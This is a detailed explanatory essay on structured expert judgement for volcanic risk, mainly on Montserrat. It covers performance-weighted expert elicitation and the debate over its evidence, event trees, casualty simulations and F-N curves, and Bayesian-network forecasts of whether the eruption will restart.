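Suppose the information scores above are the three experts' averages over all questions. Suppose also that the true answers to 20 seed questions were spread 1, 9, 9, 1 across Ann's four intervals, 5, 5, 5, 5 across Ben's and 0, 10, 10, 0 across Carla's. Without a cut-off, Ann's weight is 0.70, Carla's is 0.004 and Ben's is 0.00018. Carla, who is vague, gets about 24 times as much weight as Ben, who is overconfident. Calibration usually affects the weights much more than information does. According to Aspinall, in a group of ten experts with 20 seed questions, calibration scores can differ by a factor of more than 10,000, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of three.

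The synthetic decision maker is the weighted average of the experts' distributions:

combined distribution = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

For a single event, this is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If Ann puts the chance of a large collapse at 20% and Ben puts it at 60%, equal weights give 40%. Performance weights give 20% at full power, 21% at half power and 25% at one-third power.

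For uncertain quantities, the analyst has to average the whole distributions rather than the three values. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely, whereas averaging the distributions keeps most of the probability within the two original ranges. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distribution was close to 200.

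The cut-off exists so that an expert can get the best long-run score only by stating true beliefs. The theory does not fix the cut-off's value, so the analyst tries different ones, scores the synthetic decision maker on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the best result. Cooke's model does not search directly for the best-scoring set of weights, because on real data such weights often have little to do with how well each expert performed, and an expert could tilt answers to influence the outcome.

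This optimisation can give even an expert with a good score a weight of zero. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, one version of the optimised combination gave all the weight to the best-scoring expert. Cooke says that the others are not "rejected", because a smaller group already captures what they contributed.

That version uses item weights, which replace an expert's average information score with their score for each question. Experts who know little about a question can then reduce their influence on it by giving a wide range, but only if they recognise how little they know.

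### Seed questions and weights on Montserrat

A study of this kind normally takes between one month and one year, but on Montserrat the analysts wrote a small set of seed questions in the first weeks of the crisis. In the two that Aspinall mentions, the experts had to estimate what percentage of all deaths from volcanoes pyroclastic flows had caused, and roughly how much a well-known evacuation had cost. The questions tested how people reasoned about volcanic hazards rather than their scholarship.

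Over the next nine years, more than 70 scientists and technical staff answered these questions. At full power, the highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. The ratio fell to 174 at half power and 27 at one-third power. Cooke's formula predicts a fall of about this size. A calibration score that is 1/48,000 of a perfect score at full power is about 1/150 of it at half power and 1/23 at one-third power.

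Aspinall (2005), in *Performance-based expert judgement*, says the volcano work typically used a low power setting to limit the range of weights. The main benefit was that people accepted the method more readily. Those who commission an elicitation often doubt whether the seed questions measure the right thing, and Aspinall says this was true on Montserrat. A weight ratio of 27 to 1 is easier to defend to them, and to the scientists, than one of 48,000 to 1. The low setting also gave some influence to almost everyone on the monitoring team, including local technicians who had more direct experience of the eruption than some visiting scientists. Aspinall thinks a traditional hierarchy would have ignored these technicians. Because people gave their answers semi-confidentially, they could state an unpopular view without defending it in front of colleagues or politicians.

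As the analysts reduced the power, the answer became vaguer. The synthetic decision maker's calibration score stayed nearly constant, but its information score fell because its distribution had to cover more of the extreme values that low-scoring experts had given. Aspinall defends the result as a conservative picture of the scientific uncertainty. This is partly right, since the scientists were uncertain, but some of the extra width came from people whose answers to the seed questions gave reason to trust them less. A wider distribution also doesn't always lead to more caution. In the example above, Ben's estimate raised the combined probability of a collapse, but an estimate of 1% would have lowered it.

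Analysts in other fields have made similar compromises. In a study of British dams with 11 experts, the organisers first limited the highest weight to 100 times the lowest, then tried a stricter version that gave weight only to the top six experts. For one quantity, the median was 987 in one version and 1,470 in the other, but the 90% range covered several orders of magnitude in both. Most of the other results also changed little, because the five excluded experts had little weight in the first version.

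The method depends on the assumption that people who do well on the seed questions also do well on the target questions. Someone who can estimate the cost of an evacuation may not be able to estimate the chance that a dome will collapse to the north. Aspinall concedes that calibration is harder to justify for volcanic hazards than in fields like meteorology, where forecasters can check their forecasts every day. Some of the Montserrat forecasts could eventually be compared with what happened, and their record is a more direct test than any set of seed questions.

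### What weighting can change

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi forces set fire to oil wells in Kuwait, and the smoke spread over the country for months. Researchers at Harvard later estimated how many people the smoke had killed, to support Kuwait's claim for reparations. Nobody could count these deaths directly, because the fine particles in smoke kill through heart and lung diseases that also have other causes.

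Aspinall (2013), in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, reports the best estimates of six experts: 13, 32, 54, 110, 164 and 2,874 deaths. The simple average of these numbers is 541, almost all of it due to one expert. The combined distributions gave much lower figures:

| Method | Deaths | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 82 | 18 to 400 |
| Performance weights | 35 | 16 to 54 |

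Performance weighting cut the estimate by more than half and made the range about a tenth as wide. Three of the six experts had best estimates above the top of the new range. The result alone does not show whether the method removed a great deal of noise or produced false precision, because that depends on whether the seed questions identified the right experts.

The claim used the figure of about 35 deaths. According to Aspinall, the UN commission deciding the claim eventually refused to admit this form of evidence because it was "not actual data". That seems harsh, since no actual count was possible, but a claimant in such a case has to persuade people who did not choose the experts or the seed questions and can see that a different weighting rule more than doubles the estimated number of deaths.

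Weighting cannot correct a mistake all the experts share. Aspinall also describes an elicitation about XMRV, a virus that some researchers had linked to chronic fatigue syndrome. An international group of specialists answered 17 seed questions, two of which the organisers later dropped for ambiguous wording. The weighted estimate was that one in 279 US adults carried the virus, and the group considered its estimates reasonable. Other researchers then showed that the virus had arisen in a laboratory and contaminated the samples. The seed questions could measure how well the specialists expressed their uncertainty, but the specialists had all assumed that there was an infection to measure.

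### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Nobody ever learns the answer to most target questions, including the one about Kuwait, so researchers test the method on seed questions alone. They use cross-validation, calculating the weights from some of the seed questions and checking how well the weighted combination does on the rest.

Colson and Cooke cross-validated the model on 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They set the weights using about 80% of a study's seed questions, then compared performance weights with equal weights on the remaining questions, scoring each by the product of calibration and information. They repeated this for every possible choice of the 80%. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If neither method were better, the chance of 26 or more wins would be about 1 in 1,000. Performance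 weights won in 32 of the 33 studies when Colson and Cooke calculated and tested the weights on the same questions, but that test is clearly biased in the method's favor.

Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and performance weights outperformed equal weights in 42 of them. They did better because they were more informative, even though their average calibration score was lower (0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights). In the earlier set of studies, their information score was about twice as high, which corresponds to 90% ranges about half as wide. Accepting slightly worse calibration for much narrower ranges is often reasonable. It is less so for an official deciding whether people may sleep in a village below a volcano, because people are more likely to be caught unprepared when the true value falls outside the range.

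Results also varied widely around the averages. In a study of surgical procedures, the combined score with performance weights was only 0.44 times the score with equal weights, while in a study of flight crew errors it was 7.5 times the score with equal weights. The number of experts and the number of seed questions explained little of this variation. The method did best when at least one expert on the panel was very well calibrated.

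Individual experts' weights can also be unstable. Cooke and colleagues describe a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, from which 13 questions can be chosen in 560 ways. Eight experts received some weight under at least one choice. For seven of them, the share ranged from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions the analysts left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general but cannot validate a particular set of weights.

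They also examined single best estimates. When analysts averaged the experts' medians, the typical error was 65% larger than with performance-weighted distributions and 46% larger than with equally weighted ones, so equal weights produced errors only about 13% larger than performance weights. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and averaging their distributions instead of their medians, which requires no seed questions.

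Critics have questioned the evidence for performance weights for years. In 2008 Clemen left out one seed question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights beat equal weights in nine, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same approach on 40 studies and found no significant difference. Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrated this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gave heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gave it 0.2. They have done equally well, so they get equal weights, and the combined probability of heads is 0.5. If one of the tails is left out, the expert who favoured heads looks four times as good and gets four-fifths of the weight. The combined probability for the missing tail is then only 0.32. Leaving out a head has the same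 effect in reverse.

The coin example is convincing but limited. Holding back 20% of the questions should cause some of the same bias, so that bias probably did not produce the 26 wins out of 33. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tested every possible split of the questions in 62 mostly older studies, and performance weights won in 45.

The use of seed questions to weight experts is also disputed. Bolger and Rowe (2015) criticised it in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*. Cooke (2015), in a commentary also titled *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, responded that their evaluation had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, answered that only experiments could settle the matter. The risk analyst Granger Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, shared some of the doubts about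 seed questions but rejected the argument for giving policymakers a single representation of an uncertain quantity. If experts hold two incompatible theories, an average of their answers may describe neither theory.

Cooke and colleagues have since tested whether experts differ in skill or some were just lucky with the questions. For each of the 49 studies, they randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members, and repeated this 1,000 times. If only luck separated the experts, two or three of the 49 panels should have had an average calibration score in the top 5% of their shuffled results, but 20 did. About three-quarters of the 530 experts also had calibration scores below 0.05, so equal weighting gives a lot of influence to poorly calibrated people. But the shuffling test used only seed questions, so it could not show whether the same people are also better at the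 target questions. Cooke invented the method and has co-written much of the evidence in its favour, although he has also published the data so others can check it.

Colson and Cooke left the Montserrat elicitations out of the 33 studies because the same people took part repeatedly, and the comparison required independent panels. The Montserrat scientists also used low power, which brought their weights closer to equal. The results for fully optimised weights therefore apply to Montserrat only loosely. Without optimisation, performance weights were less well calibrated than equal weights in about 30% of the 33 studies, even on the questions used to set the weights.

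### Kolumbo, 2023

Volcanologists still use the method. Kolumbo, an underwater volcano near Santorini in the Aegean Sea, erupted in 1650, and gas killed tens of people on the island. To assess future eruptions, Bevilacqua, de’ Michieli Vitturi and colleagues, including Aspinall and Sparks, used the classical model with a group of experts who met on Santorini in May 2023 and in Pisa that October (*The Kolumbo Volcanic Field, Greece*, 2025).

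A supplement to the paper, *Extended commentary of the target answers in the Kolumbo elicitation*, compares the results of equal and performance weights question by question. The results agree closely on most questions. The group gave a probability of about 60% that an eruption of the central volcano would cause a major tsunami, and judged an eruption about twice as likely to start with quiet extrusion of lava as to start explosively. Some individual answers about the 1650 eruption contradicted the known relationship between the height of an eruption column and its intensity, but the group's combined answers fitted it well. Bevilacqua and colleagues take this as a sign that the group did better than most of its members.

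The weights did matter for a few questions. Equal weights gave a 6.7% chance that carbon dioxide would escape during a period of unrest without an eruption in the next 30 years, and performance weights gave 16.9%. The higher-weighted experts seem to have done worse on the composition of the gas in 1650. The group had put hydrogen sulphide at less than 1%, so carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide should have made up nearly all the rest. Their estimated shares added up to 96% under equal weights but only about 82% under performance weights. Bevilacqua and colleagues suspect that some experts, especially the higher-weighted ones, misunderstood the problem.

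Discussion resolved some of the difficulties. When the experts compared their estimates of the size of the magma chamber, they found that they had not all been answering the same question, so they revised their answers. But another inconsistency remained. The median estimate of the chance that the next eruption would release a current of gas along the ground was about one in two, while the median for a current of carbon dioxide was less than one in five. A gas current would consist mostly of carbon dioxide, so the two questions were almost the same. The 90% ranges for both covered nearly everything from 0 to 100%, so the answers do not strictly conflict. But an analyst who put only the medians into a risk calculation would get more than twice as high a chance of a gas current from the first question as from the second.

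## From scenarios to probabilities of death: the December 1997 assessment

When the scientists met in Antigua in early December 1997, about 4,100 people still lived on Montserrat. The authorities needed to know how likely the volcano was to kill some of them within six months, and how much safer they would be if more of them moved north. The scientists divided the question into scenarios, estimated how probable each was and how many people it would kill, and combined the results by computer.

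### Evidence first, then individual answers

The experts discussed the evidence on each question before anyone answered it. One question was how much longer the eruption would last. Worldwide, 167 historic dome eruptions had lasted five years on average, and dome eruptions at other Caribbean volcanoes had lasted two to four years. The Soufrière Hills volcano had produced about half a cubic kilometre of lava in each of its five major prehistoric dome eruptions. At its current rate, the eruption would take about three more years to produce that much.

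The experts then answered separately, and software weighted and combined their answers. If the answers differed widely, the group could debate the question again and repeat the elicitation, since some people might have misread the question or missed evidence. A second debate could reduce their disagreement or harden it, and the probabilities would reflect either result. When time ran short, the group used open discussion instead of the formal procedure.

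A group of experts can share evidence and still be misled by it. All three facts about duration suggested the eruption would end within a few years, but lava continued to emerge, with pauses, until 2010. The five-year average was a particularly poor guide because it combines many short eruptions with a few very long ones. An eruption that has already lasted two and a half years is more likely than a new one to be one of the long ones, so subtracting two and a half from five underestimates the time left.

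Small groups of specialists examined some topics first. A seismologist, for example, considered whether a large Caribbean earthquake could affect the volcano, and the other scientists then criticised the findings. The group also split difficult quantities into parts that were easier to estimate. This created many questions, and Aspinall and Wadge admit that elicitation can be burdensome. The assessments therefore generally covered only 10 to 30 scenarios.

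### The event tree

An event tree starts from the volcano's present state and branches wherever events could take different courses. Each branch has a conditional probability, which is the chance of that development if everything earlier on the path has happened. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole sequence.

Aspinall reproduces a simplified tree from earlier in the eruption, with probabilities from three successive elicitations. The diagram is crowded, but this is the most natural reading of its last two forks, which cover six months:

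| First fork | Second fork | Probability of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Dome growth (0.92) | Growth stops within six months (0.10) | 0.09 |
| Dome growth (0.92) | Flows only into the Tar River valley, to the east (0.60) | 0.55 |
| Dome growth (0.92) | Flows to the north or west (0.30) | 0.28 |
| Explosive eruption (0.08) | A dome collapse exposes the magma beneath (0.64) | 0.05 |
| Explosive eruption (0.08) | Pressure inside the volcano sets it off (0.32) | 0.03 |
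| Explosive eruption (0.08) | Part of the old volcano collapses (0.04) | 0.003 |

The 0.30 in the third row is the chance that flows go north or west *if* the dome keeps growing. The chance that both happen is 0.92 × 0.30, or about 0.28. The branches at each fork exclude one another and cover every possibility, so the probabilities of the six paths add up to 1. If two branches could both happen, adding their probabilities would count some outcomes twice.

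A tree can also have too many forks. Suppose experts would give a development a 70% chance if asked directly. If the analyst splits it into four steps and the experts, reluctant to come close to certainty, give each step 80%, the product is only 41%.

The tree for December 1997 was larger. One part covered the kind of activity the volcano had already shown, and another covered an escalation. Its paths led to particular hazards, and the experts gave ranges for many of the probabilities.

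The simplified tree leaves these ranges out, although each of its probabilities also had a 90% range. The ranges can be very wide. In Aspinall's example from a later pause in the eruption, the SAC estimated the chance that a return of lava would be the next significant development within a year, with a median of 34% and a range of 6 to 66%. Aspinall explains that the scientists usually left such ranges off trees meant for the public because they made the picture too complicated, and reserved them for scientific discussions and the risk model. This made the tree readable, but the public could not tell whether the difference between two branches was larger than the uncertainty in either.

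### Where the models stopped

*Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat* (Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge, 2009) reports that the panel used elicitation to estimate the critical quantities and their uncertainties where its understanding was mainly empirical or qualitative. The amount of judgement needed varied by hazard.

Estimating the effects of ash fall needed comparatively little judgement. The scientists laid the plume model's maps over a map of the island and read off how much ash and pumice would land on the main settlement in each area. Pieces of pumice 10 cm across can injure people, and pieces 20 cm across will go through most roofs. An explosion three times as intense as the reference explosion of September 1996 would cause no serious harm outside the evacuated area. At ten times the reference intensity, people could protect themselves from falling pumice by going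 indoors promptly and wearing helmets, but roofs might collapse under the ash. At thirty times, the more southerly settlements would be in serious trouble.

The model could not estimate the chance of such an explosion, so the experts did. They then used wind records to divide that chance between wind directions. For an explosion ten times as intense as the reference, the assessment gave a probability of 1 in 1,000 that it would happen with the usual east–west winds and 1 in 8,500 that the ash would go north or north-west. The second figure is about a tenth of the total, which matches the share of the year when the wind blows that way. About 40 people would die in that case, instead of 10, because the ash would fall where people lived.

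Pyroclastic flows required much more judgement. Sparks and Aspinall describe how the panel assessed the Belham valley in 2002. Run-out models had shown how large a collapse had to be to reach the lower valley, but not whether one would go that way. Collapses mostly followed the direction of dome growth, which was not random. Older domes seemed to buttress some sides of the volcano, and new lobes of lava tended to turn away from lobes that had stalled. So far, all the collapses triggered by rain had gone east. Not every change in growth direction led to a large collapse. The eruption might also stop, or a large collapse on another side might remove the threat.

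The panel turned these considerations into probabilities for collapses of different sizes towards the valley. It based the chance of death on the historical record, in which flows and surges had killed about 90% of people in the areas they hit directly. If, for example, the panel had given a 50% chance of a large enough collapse within six months and a 20% chance that it would head for the valley, someone who never left the lower valley would have had a 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 9% chance of dying. The run-out model only helps define what counts as "large enough". If the experts had put the chance for the direction at 40% instead of 20%, the risk would have doubled.

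### An eruption without precedent on the island

Judgement mattered most in estimating the chance of an eruption 100 times as intense as any so far. The worldwide record gives an average volcano a 1 in 75,000 chance of such an eruption in any six months. Montserrat's own record adds little, because 30,000 years without one can't rule out a rate nearly four times the world average. At that rate, about 1 in 10,000 a year, there would still be a 5% probability of no such eruption in 30,000 years.

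The record is even weaker evidence if one counts eruptions instead of years, which makes sense for a volcano that is already erupting. None of the five prehistoric dome eruptions seems to have led to an explosion on this scale, but if each had carried a one-in-three chance of doing so, there would still have been about a 13% chance that none did. Counting eruptions therefore hardly limits how likely such an explosion could have been, although counting years suggests that the danger was tiny.

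The experts therefore relied on what they knew about the volcano. Many saw Soufrière Hills as a fairly small system whose magma flowed freely to the surface and had the chemistry and crystal content typical of volcanoes that build domes. In the Caribbean, only the largest volcanic centres, on Dominica and St Lucia, had produced eruptions of this size in the past 30,000 years, and they had long records of large explosions. But the first very large eruption at any volcano has no precedent there, and everyone in the group accepted that their understanding was limited, so nobody answered that such an eruption was impossible.

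The combined probability reflected both the statistics and these opinions, but no formula connected them. Suppose one expert thinks the current eruption raises the worldwide figure 100-fold and the stiff magma lowers it 10-fold, which gives 1 in 7,500. Another expert, who accepts the same facts but thinks the eruption raises the figure 10-fold and the magma lowers it 100-fold, would get 1 in 750,000. The scientists still had good reason to include a number, because omitting the possible eruption from the calculation would have treated its probability as zero.

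### The casualty simulation

The assessors divided the island into five areas, from area 1 in the far north to area 5 nearest the volcano. Area 5 was already empty. Area 4 had 134 residents, area 3 had 619, area 2 had 2,248 and area 1 had 1,088.

Each run of a Monte Carlo simulation represents one possible course of the next six months. The computer picks a value for each uncertain quantity from the range the experts or models have given. It then uses random numbers to decide which events happen, and adds up the deaths in each area. If 1,000 of 100,000 runs end with ten or more deaths, the estimated probability of that outcome is 1%. Rare outcomes need many runs because an outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will occur only about ten times in 100,000 runs, and chance alone makes that count vary by about a third. More runs reduce this noise but don't improve the experts' estimates.

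In CIO's *Playing with Fire*, Aspinall says that this kind of analysis needed "the biggest computer in the world" thirty years earlier, but now takes only a laptop and a spreadsheet. The Montserrat model covered deaths from flows and surges, falling blocks and ash, but Aspinall notes that it excluded those from mudflows.

The assessment published ten specific scenarios with their probabilities and likely death tolls, assuming that people stayed where they were living in December 1997. Explosions are again multiples of the reference explosion. Multiplying probability by deaths gives the last column:

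| Scenario | Probability in six months | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dome collapse of 10 million m³ into the Belham valley | 1 in 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Dome collapse of 30 million m³ into the Belham valley | 1 in 125 | 15 | 0.12 |
| Explosion, 10 times: surges from the falling column | 1 in 500 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Explosion, 10 times: ash in east–west winds | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
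| Explosion, 30 times: surges from the falling column | 1 in 2,000 | 190 | 0.10 |
| Dome collapse of 100 million m³ into the Belham valley | 1 in 2,000 | 115 | 0.06 |
| Explosion, 30 times: ash in east–west winds | 1 in 3,000 | 40 | 0.01 |
| Collapse and explosion, 3 times: blast to the north-west | 1 in 4,000 | 40 | 0.01 |
| Explosion, 10 times: ash to the north and north-west | 1 in 8,500 | 40 | 0.005 |
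| Collapse and explosion, 10 times: blast to the north | 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 0.008 |

The expected deaths over six months add up to about one. Half of the total comes from the most likely scenario, a collapse that would kill about five people. The three scenarios that would kill 100 or more have a combined probability of only about 1 in 330, but they account for a third of the expected deaths. The assessment also listed other collapses followed by sideways blasts, which might kill 190 people or more, with probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

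The table also lets readers check the simulation by hand. The probabilities of the four scenarios that would kill at least 50 people add up to 0.31%, compared with 0.3 to 1.0% in the simulation. Every scenario except the first would kill at least ten people, and these add up to 1.3%, compared with 1.0 to 1.5% in the simulation. All ten scenarios together give an 11.3% probability of at least one death, within the simulated range of 9 to 13%.

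The check fails only for five or more deaths. All ten scenarios meet that threshold, so the table would again give 11.3%, but the simulation gave 2.5 to 5%. The table has a single typical death toll for each scenario, whereas the toll varied in the simulation. Fewer than five people must have died in most of the simulated collapses of 10 million cubic metres.

### What moving people would change

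The assessors repeated the simulation with the same volcanic hazards but with people living in different places. The "strict exclusion" option emptied area 4, and "North of Lawyer's" emptied area 3 as well. The most drastic option put everyone in area 1.

| Where people live | As in December 1997 | Strict exclusion | North of Lawyer's | All in area 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who would have to move | 0 | 134 | 753 | 3,001 |
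| Chance of 1 or more deaths | 9–13% | 0.35–0.5% | 0.18–0.22% | 0.12–0.15% |
| Chance of 5 or more | 2.5–5% | 0.32–0.45% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| Chance of 10 or more | 1.0–1.5% | 0.26–0.35% | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| Chance of 50 or more | 0.3–1.0% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.02% |

Moving the 134 people in area 4, about 3% of the population, would have made it 26 times less likely that anyone died. The most common deadly event was a moderate collapse into the Belham valley, which threatened hardly anyone outside that area. After the move, the collapse would still have had a 1 in 10 chance of happening, but it would probably have killed nobody.

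The chance of 50 or more deaths would have fallen much less, from 0.3–1.0% to 0.2%. Killing that many people takes a large explosion or an enormous collapse, and those reach much farther north. Nearly 3,000 people would still have lived in areas 2 and 3, where the strict-exclusion model placed 85 of the 134 evacuees. Fatal half-years would have been much rarer, but about half of them would have had 50 or more deaths, compared with 3–8% with the existing population.

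Clearing area 3 as well would have roughly halved the remaining chance of any death. It would have had a larger effect on the chance of 50 or more deaths, making it about seven times lower, because the large surges would have killed most of their victims in that area. The last step would have moved another 2,248 people but cut the chance of 50 or more deaths only from 0.03% to 0.02%.

### The shape of the F-N curve

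An F-N curve shows the same results for every possible number of deaths. The horizontal axis is the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is the probability of N or more deaths, both usually on logarithmic scales. The curve never rises as N increases, because any outcome with 50 or more deaths also has ten or more. It is steeper across ranges of death tolls that contain more of the outcomes.

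For industrial plants, these curves are typically close to straight lines. Aspinall and Wadge explain that volcanic curves have humps and sudden changes of slope because an erupting volcano can harm people in several ways, each with its own probability, reach and typical death toll. The strict-exclusion curve from December 1997 is an extreme case. The probability falls by only about half between one death and 50, because small events would not reach anyone and a death toll below 50 would therefore be unusual. The curve then drops steeply, from 1 in 1,000 at about 90 deaths to 1 in 10,000 at about 180, because even the largest scenarios would kill a limited number of people.

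With the existing population, the curve falls about ninefold between one and ten deaths because moderate collapses no longer contribute. It then flattens between ten and 50 before falling again. A planner who extended a straight line from the chance of a single death alone could badly misjudge the chance of a disaster. A line on which ten times as many deaths are always ten times less likely would put the strict-exclusion chance of 50 or more deaths at about 0.01%, a twentieth of the simulated figure.

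Each curve also depends on uncertain inputs, so the assessors produced families of curves to see how much the results might vary. With the existing population, the death toll at the 1 in 1,000 probability level could be from 90 to 165. The uncertainty grew at lower probabilities, where the experts had the least information. The published curve for the existing population lay near the 84th percentile of its family, so about five in six of the alternative curves were lower. The assessors considered this suitably cautious.

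The lower bound for the existing population just overlapped the upper bound for strict exclusion, and the assessors called the difference marginal in strict statistical terms. This comparison understates the benefit of strict exclusion, because the two curves share most of their uncertainty. If large explosions are more likely than the experts thought, both curves go up. For any given set of hazard probabilities, moving 134 people out of the most exposed inhabited area would almost certainly reduce the expected deaths. A fairer test would compare the two populations within each simulated run. When area 3 was cleared as well, the bounds did not overlap with those for the existing population.

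One of the published tables also contains a small inconsistency. Under strict exclusion, it lists at least one death at the 1 in 100 probability level, although the simulated chance of any death was no more than 1 in 200.

The scientists drew new curves as the eruption went on, and Aspinall's slides show five sets from between December 1997 and December 1999. Aspinall says that changes between sets strictly reflect the scientists' perceptions of the volcano. If the experts became more worried while the volcano stayed the same, the curve would rise just as it would if the danger had increased.

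Comparing options on a single date avoids some of this difficulty. Sparks and Aspinall report that evacuating the Belham valley in 2002 lowered the societal risk curve tenfold, to below the curve for hurricanes and close to the one for earthquakes.

### One person's risk

Societal risk depends on how many people live in an area, but a resident may care more about individual risk per annum. The December assessment gave a figure for each area and classified it on a scale used by the UK's Chief Medical Officer:

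| Area | Chance of death in a year | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (evacuated) | 1 in 100 | High |
| 4 | 1 in 450 | Moderate |
| 3 | 1 in 5,000 | Low |
| 2 | 1 in 120,000 | Minimal |
| 1 | 1 in 200,000 | Minimal |

For comparison, the scale put a 40-year-old's annual risk of dying from natural causes at 1 in 850, the risk from influenza at 1 in 5,000 and the risk from road accidents at 1 in 8,000. For a 40-year-old in area 4, the volcano was about twice as dangerous as all natural causes combined. In area 2 it was far less dangerous than road accidents. The largest drop in risk between neighbouring areas was 24-fold, from area 3 to area 2. According to Aspinall and Wadge, the authorities on Montserrat liked charts that set volcanic risks beside everyday ones.

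The individual risks do not match the scenario table. Multiplying each area's risk by its population and adding the results gives about 0.45 deaths a year, while the scenarios give about one death every six months, roughly four times as many. The two calculations may rest on different assumptions about warnings or about where people would be when an event began. The individual risks are better read as rough magnitudes than as precise odds, but those for areas 4 and 2 differ so much that an error of this size would not change their order.

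A single figure for an area also hides differences within it, because people who live beside a valley may face much more danger than others in the same area. Sparks (2009), in *The assessment of volcanic hazards, vulnerability, risk and uncertainty*, points out that administrators need well-defined boundaries, but that no boundary can separate completely safe places from unsafe ones. Neighbours on either side of a boundary face almost the same danger. Sparks adds that risk depends on people's behaviour as well as on the hazard. In December 1997 the scientists generally expected monitoring to give warning of an eruption much larger than any so far, but a warning would save lives only if people heard it and left.

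These probabilities applied to the volcano as it was when the experts judged it. Aspinall and Wadge say an assessment is valid only until the next significant event changes the conditions it was based on. The first assessment became outdated at about 3 a.m. on 26 December 1997, when part of the volcano's old southern wall gave way and the dome behind it collapsed. Within about 15 minutes, flows and surges had devastated part of the island's evacuated south-west. Lava soon began to build a new dome in the gap, and the scientists produced their next set of casualty curves in April 1998.

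## Forecasting whether a quiet volcano will erupt again

After lava stopped emerging in February 2010, the danger to people on Montserrat depended mainly on whether it would start again. *Understanding causality and uncertainty in volcanic observations* (Sheldrake, Aspinall and colleagues, 2017) lists the SAC's criteria for calling the eruption over. Three conditions had to hold together for at least a year: no low-frequency earthquakes, which accompany moving magma and gas; sulphur dioxide emissions below 50 tonnes a day, the smallest output the instruments could detect; and no ground movement that could mean pressure was building at depth. The volcano did not meet these conditions in 2013 and does not meet them now. But failing to meet them did not show how likely a restart was, so the committee still needed to estimate a probability.

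### How a Bayesian network works

A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Some of the causes are hidden, such as magma rising several kilometres underground. The effects include things that instruments can measure, and the eruption itself. Experts estimate how likely each effect is if its cause is present, and how likely it is if the cause is absent. When an analyst enters an observation, the software works back to the probabilities of the hidden causes, and from those forward to the probability of an eruption. For a single observation, the rule is

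odds after = odds before × P(observation, if the volcano restarts) / P(observation, if it does not)

Odds are a probability divided by the probability of the opposite, so a 20% chance is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

With an event tree, experts have to estimate how likely an eruption is when the ground is swelling, and the record of past eruptions contains few cases they can use. With a network, they estimate how likely the ground is to swell if magma is rising, which physical models can partly inform. The network's arrows show the causes and effects in the physical account, and experts judge the strength of each link.

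### Aspinall's demonstration

In July 2013 Aspinall demonstrated a network for the Soufrière Hills volcano. It had two hidden causes: whether magma was ascending, and whether the supply of basalt, a hotter magma from greater depth, had stopped. The main observations were the same three as in the SAC's criteria. Further nodes represented the reliability of the measurements, so that a doubtful reading would change the forecast less. Aspinall entered the observations in two steps:

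| Observations entered | Magma ascending | Restart | Odds of restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 22.8% | 0.295 |
| Deep inflation and high gas output | 56.1% | 42.1% | 0.727 |
| The same, plus low-frequency earthquakes | 84.0% | 63.0% | 1.703 |

Inflation and gas together multiplied the odds of a restart by about 2.5, and the earthquakes multiplied them by another 2.3.

The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the second step. They imply that a restart had about a 75% chance if magma was ascending and almost none if it was not. They also imply that low-frequency earthquakes had about a 93% chance of occurring if magma was ascending and 23% if it was not. Observing these earthquakes therefore multiplied the odds of ascending magma by about four, which raised its probability from 56% to 84%. The probability of a restart was then three-quarters of 84%, or 63%.

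If there had been no earthquakes, the chance of a restart would have fallen from 42% to about 8%, using the same figures. An observation can raise a probability only if its absence would have lowered it, so volcanologists would be wrong to treat every result as a reason for more concern.

The first step assumes that inflation and gas are strong evidence that basalt is still arriving. Aspinall's network started with a 50% chance that the basalt supply had stopped, and these two observations reduced it to 6.6%. This reduction assumes that the observations are 14 times as likely if basalt is still arriving as if it has stopped. Volcanologists have since disagreed about whether inflation is such strong evidence.

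### The October 2013 elicitation

Three months after Aspinall's talk, ten experts from the observatory and the SAC supplied probabilities for another network. Sheldrake and colleagues asked when the volcano would next erupt, assuming it eventually would. They began with its long-run behaviour, then added the monitoring data.

For long-term forecasts, the hidden state was the volcano's "eruptive regime". In a persistent regime, a volcano spends roughly as much time erupting as resting, as Soufrière Hills had since 1995. In an episodic regime, it rests far longer than it erupts, as Soufrière Hills had in the centuries before. The experts judged the regime from the trend in past eruptions and from the gas that had kept escaping since 2010. They thought the volcano was more than twice as likely to still be in a persistent regime as in an episodic one, mostly because of the gas.

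For the monitoring data, the hidden state was whether anything in the shallow magma system was making an eruption more likely. The experts made separate judgements of this from gas, earthquakes and satellite measurements of ground movement. The network then averaged the three judgements, giving more weight to the less uncertain ones: 41% to gas, 38% to ground movement and 21% to earthquakes.

| Next eruption | From long-run behaviour | After adding monitoring data |
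|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 38% | 32% |
| In 1 to 5 years | 38% | 35% |
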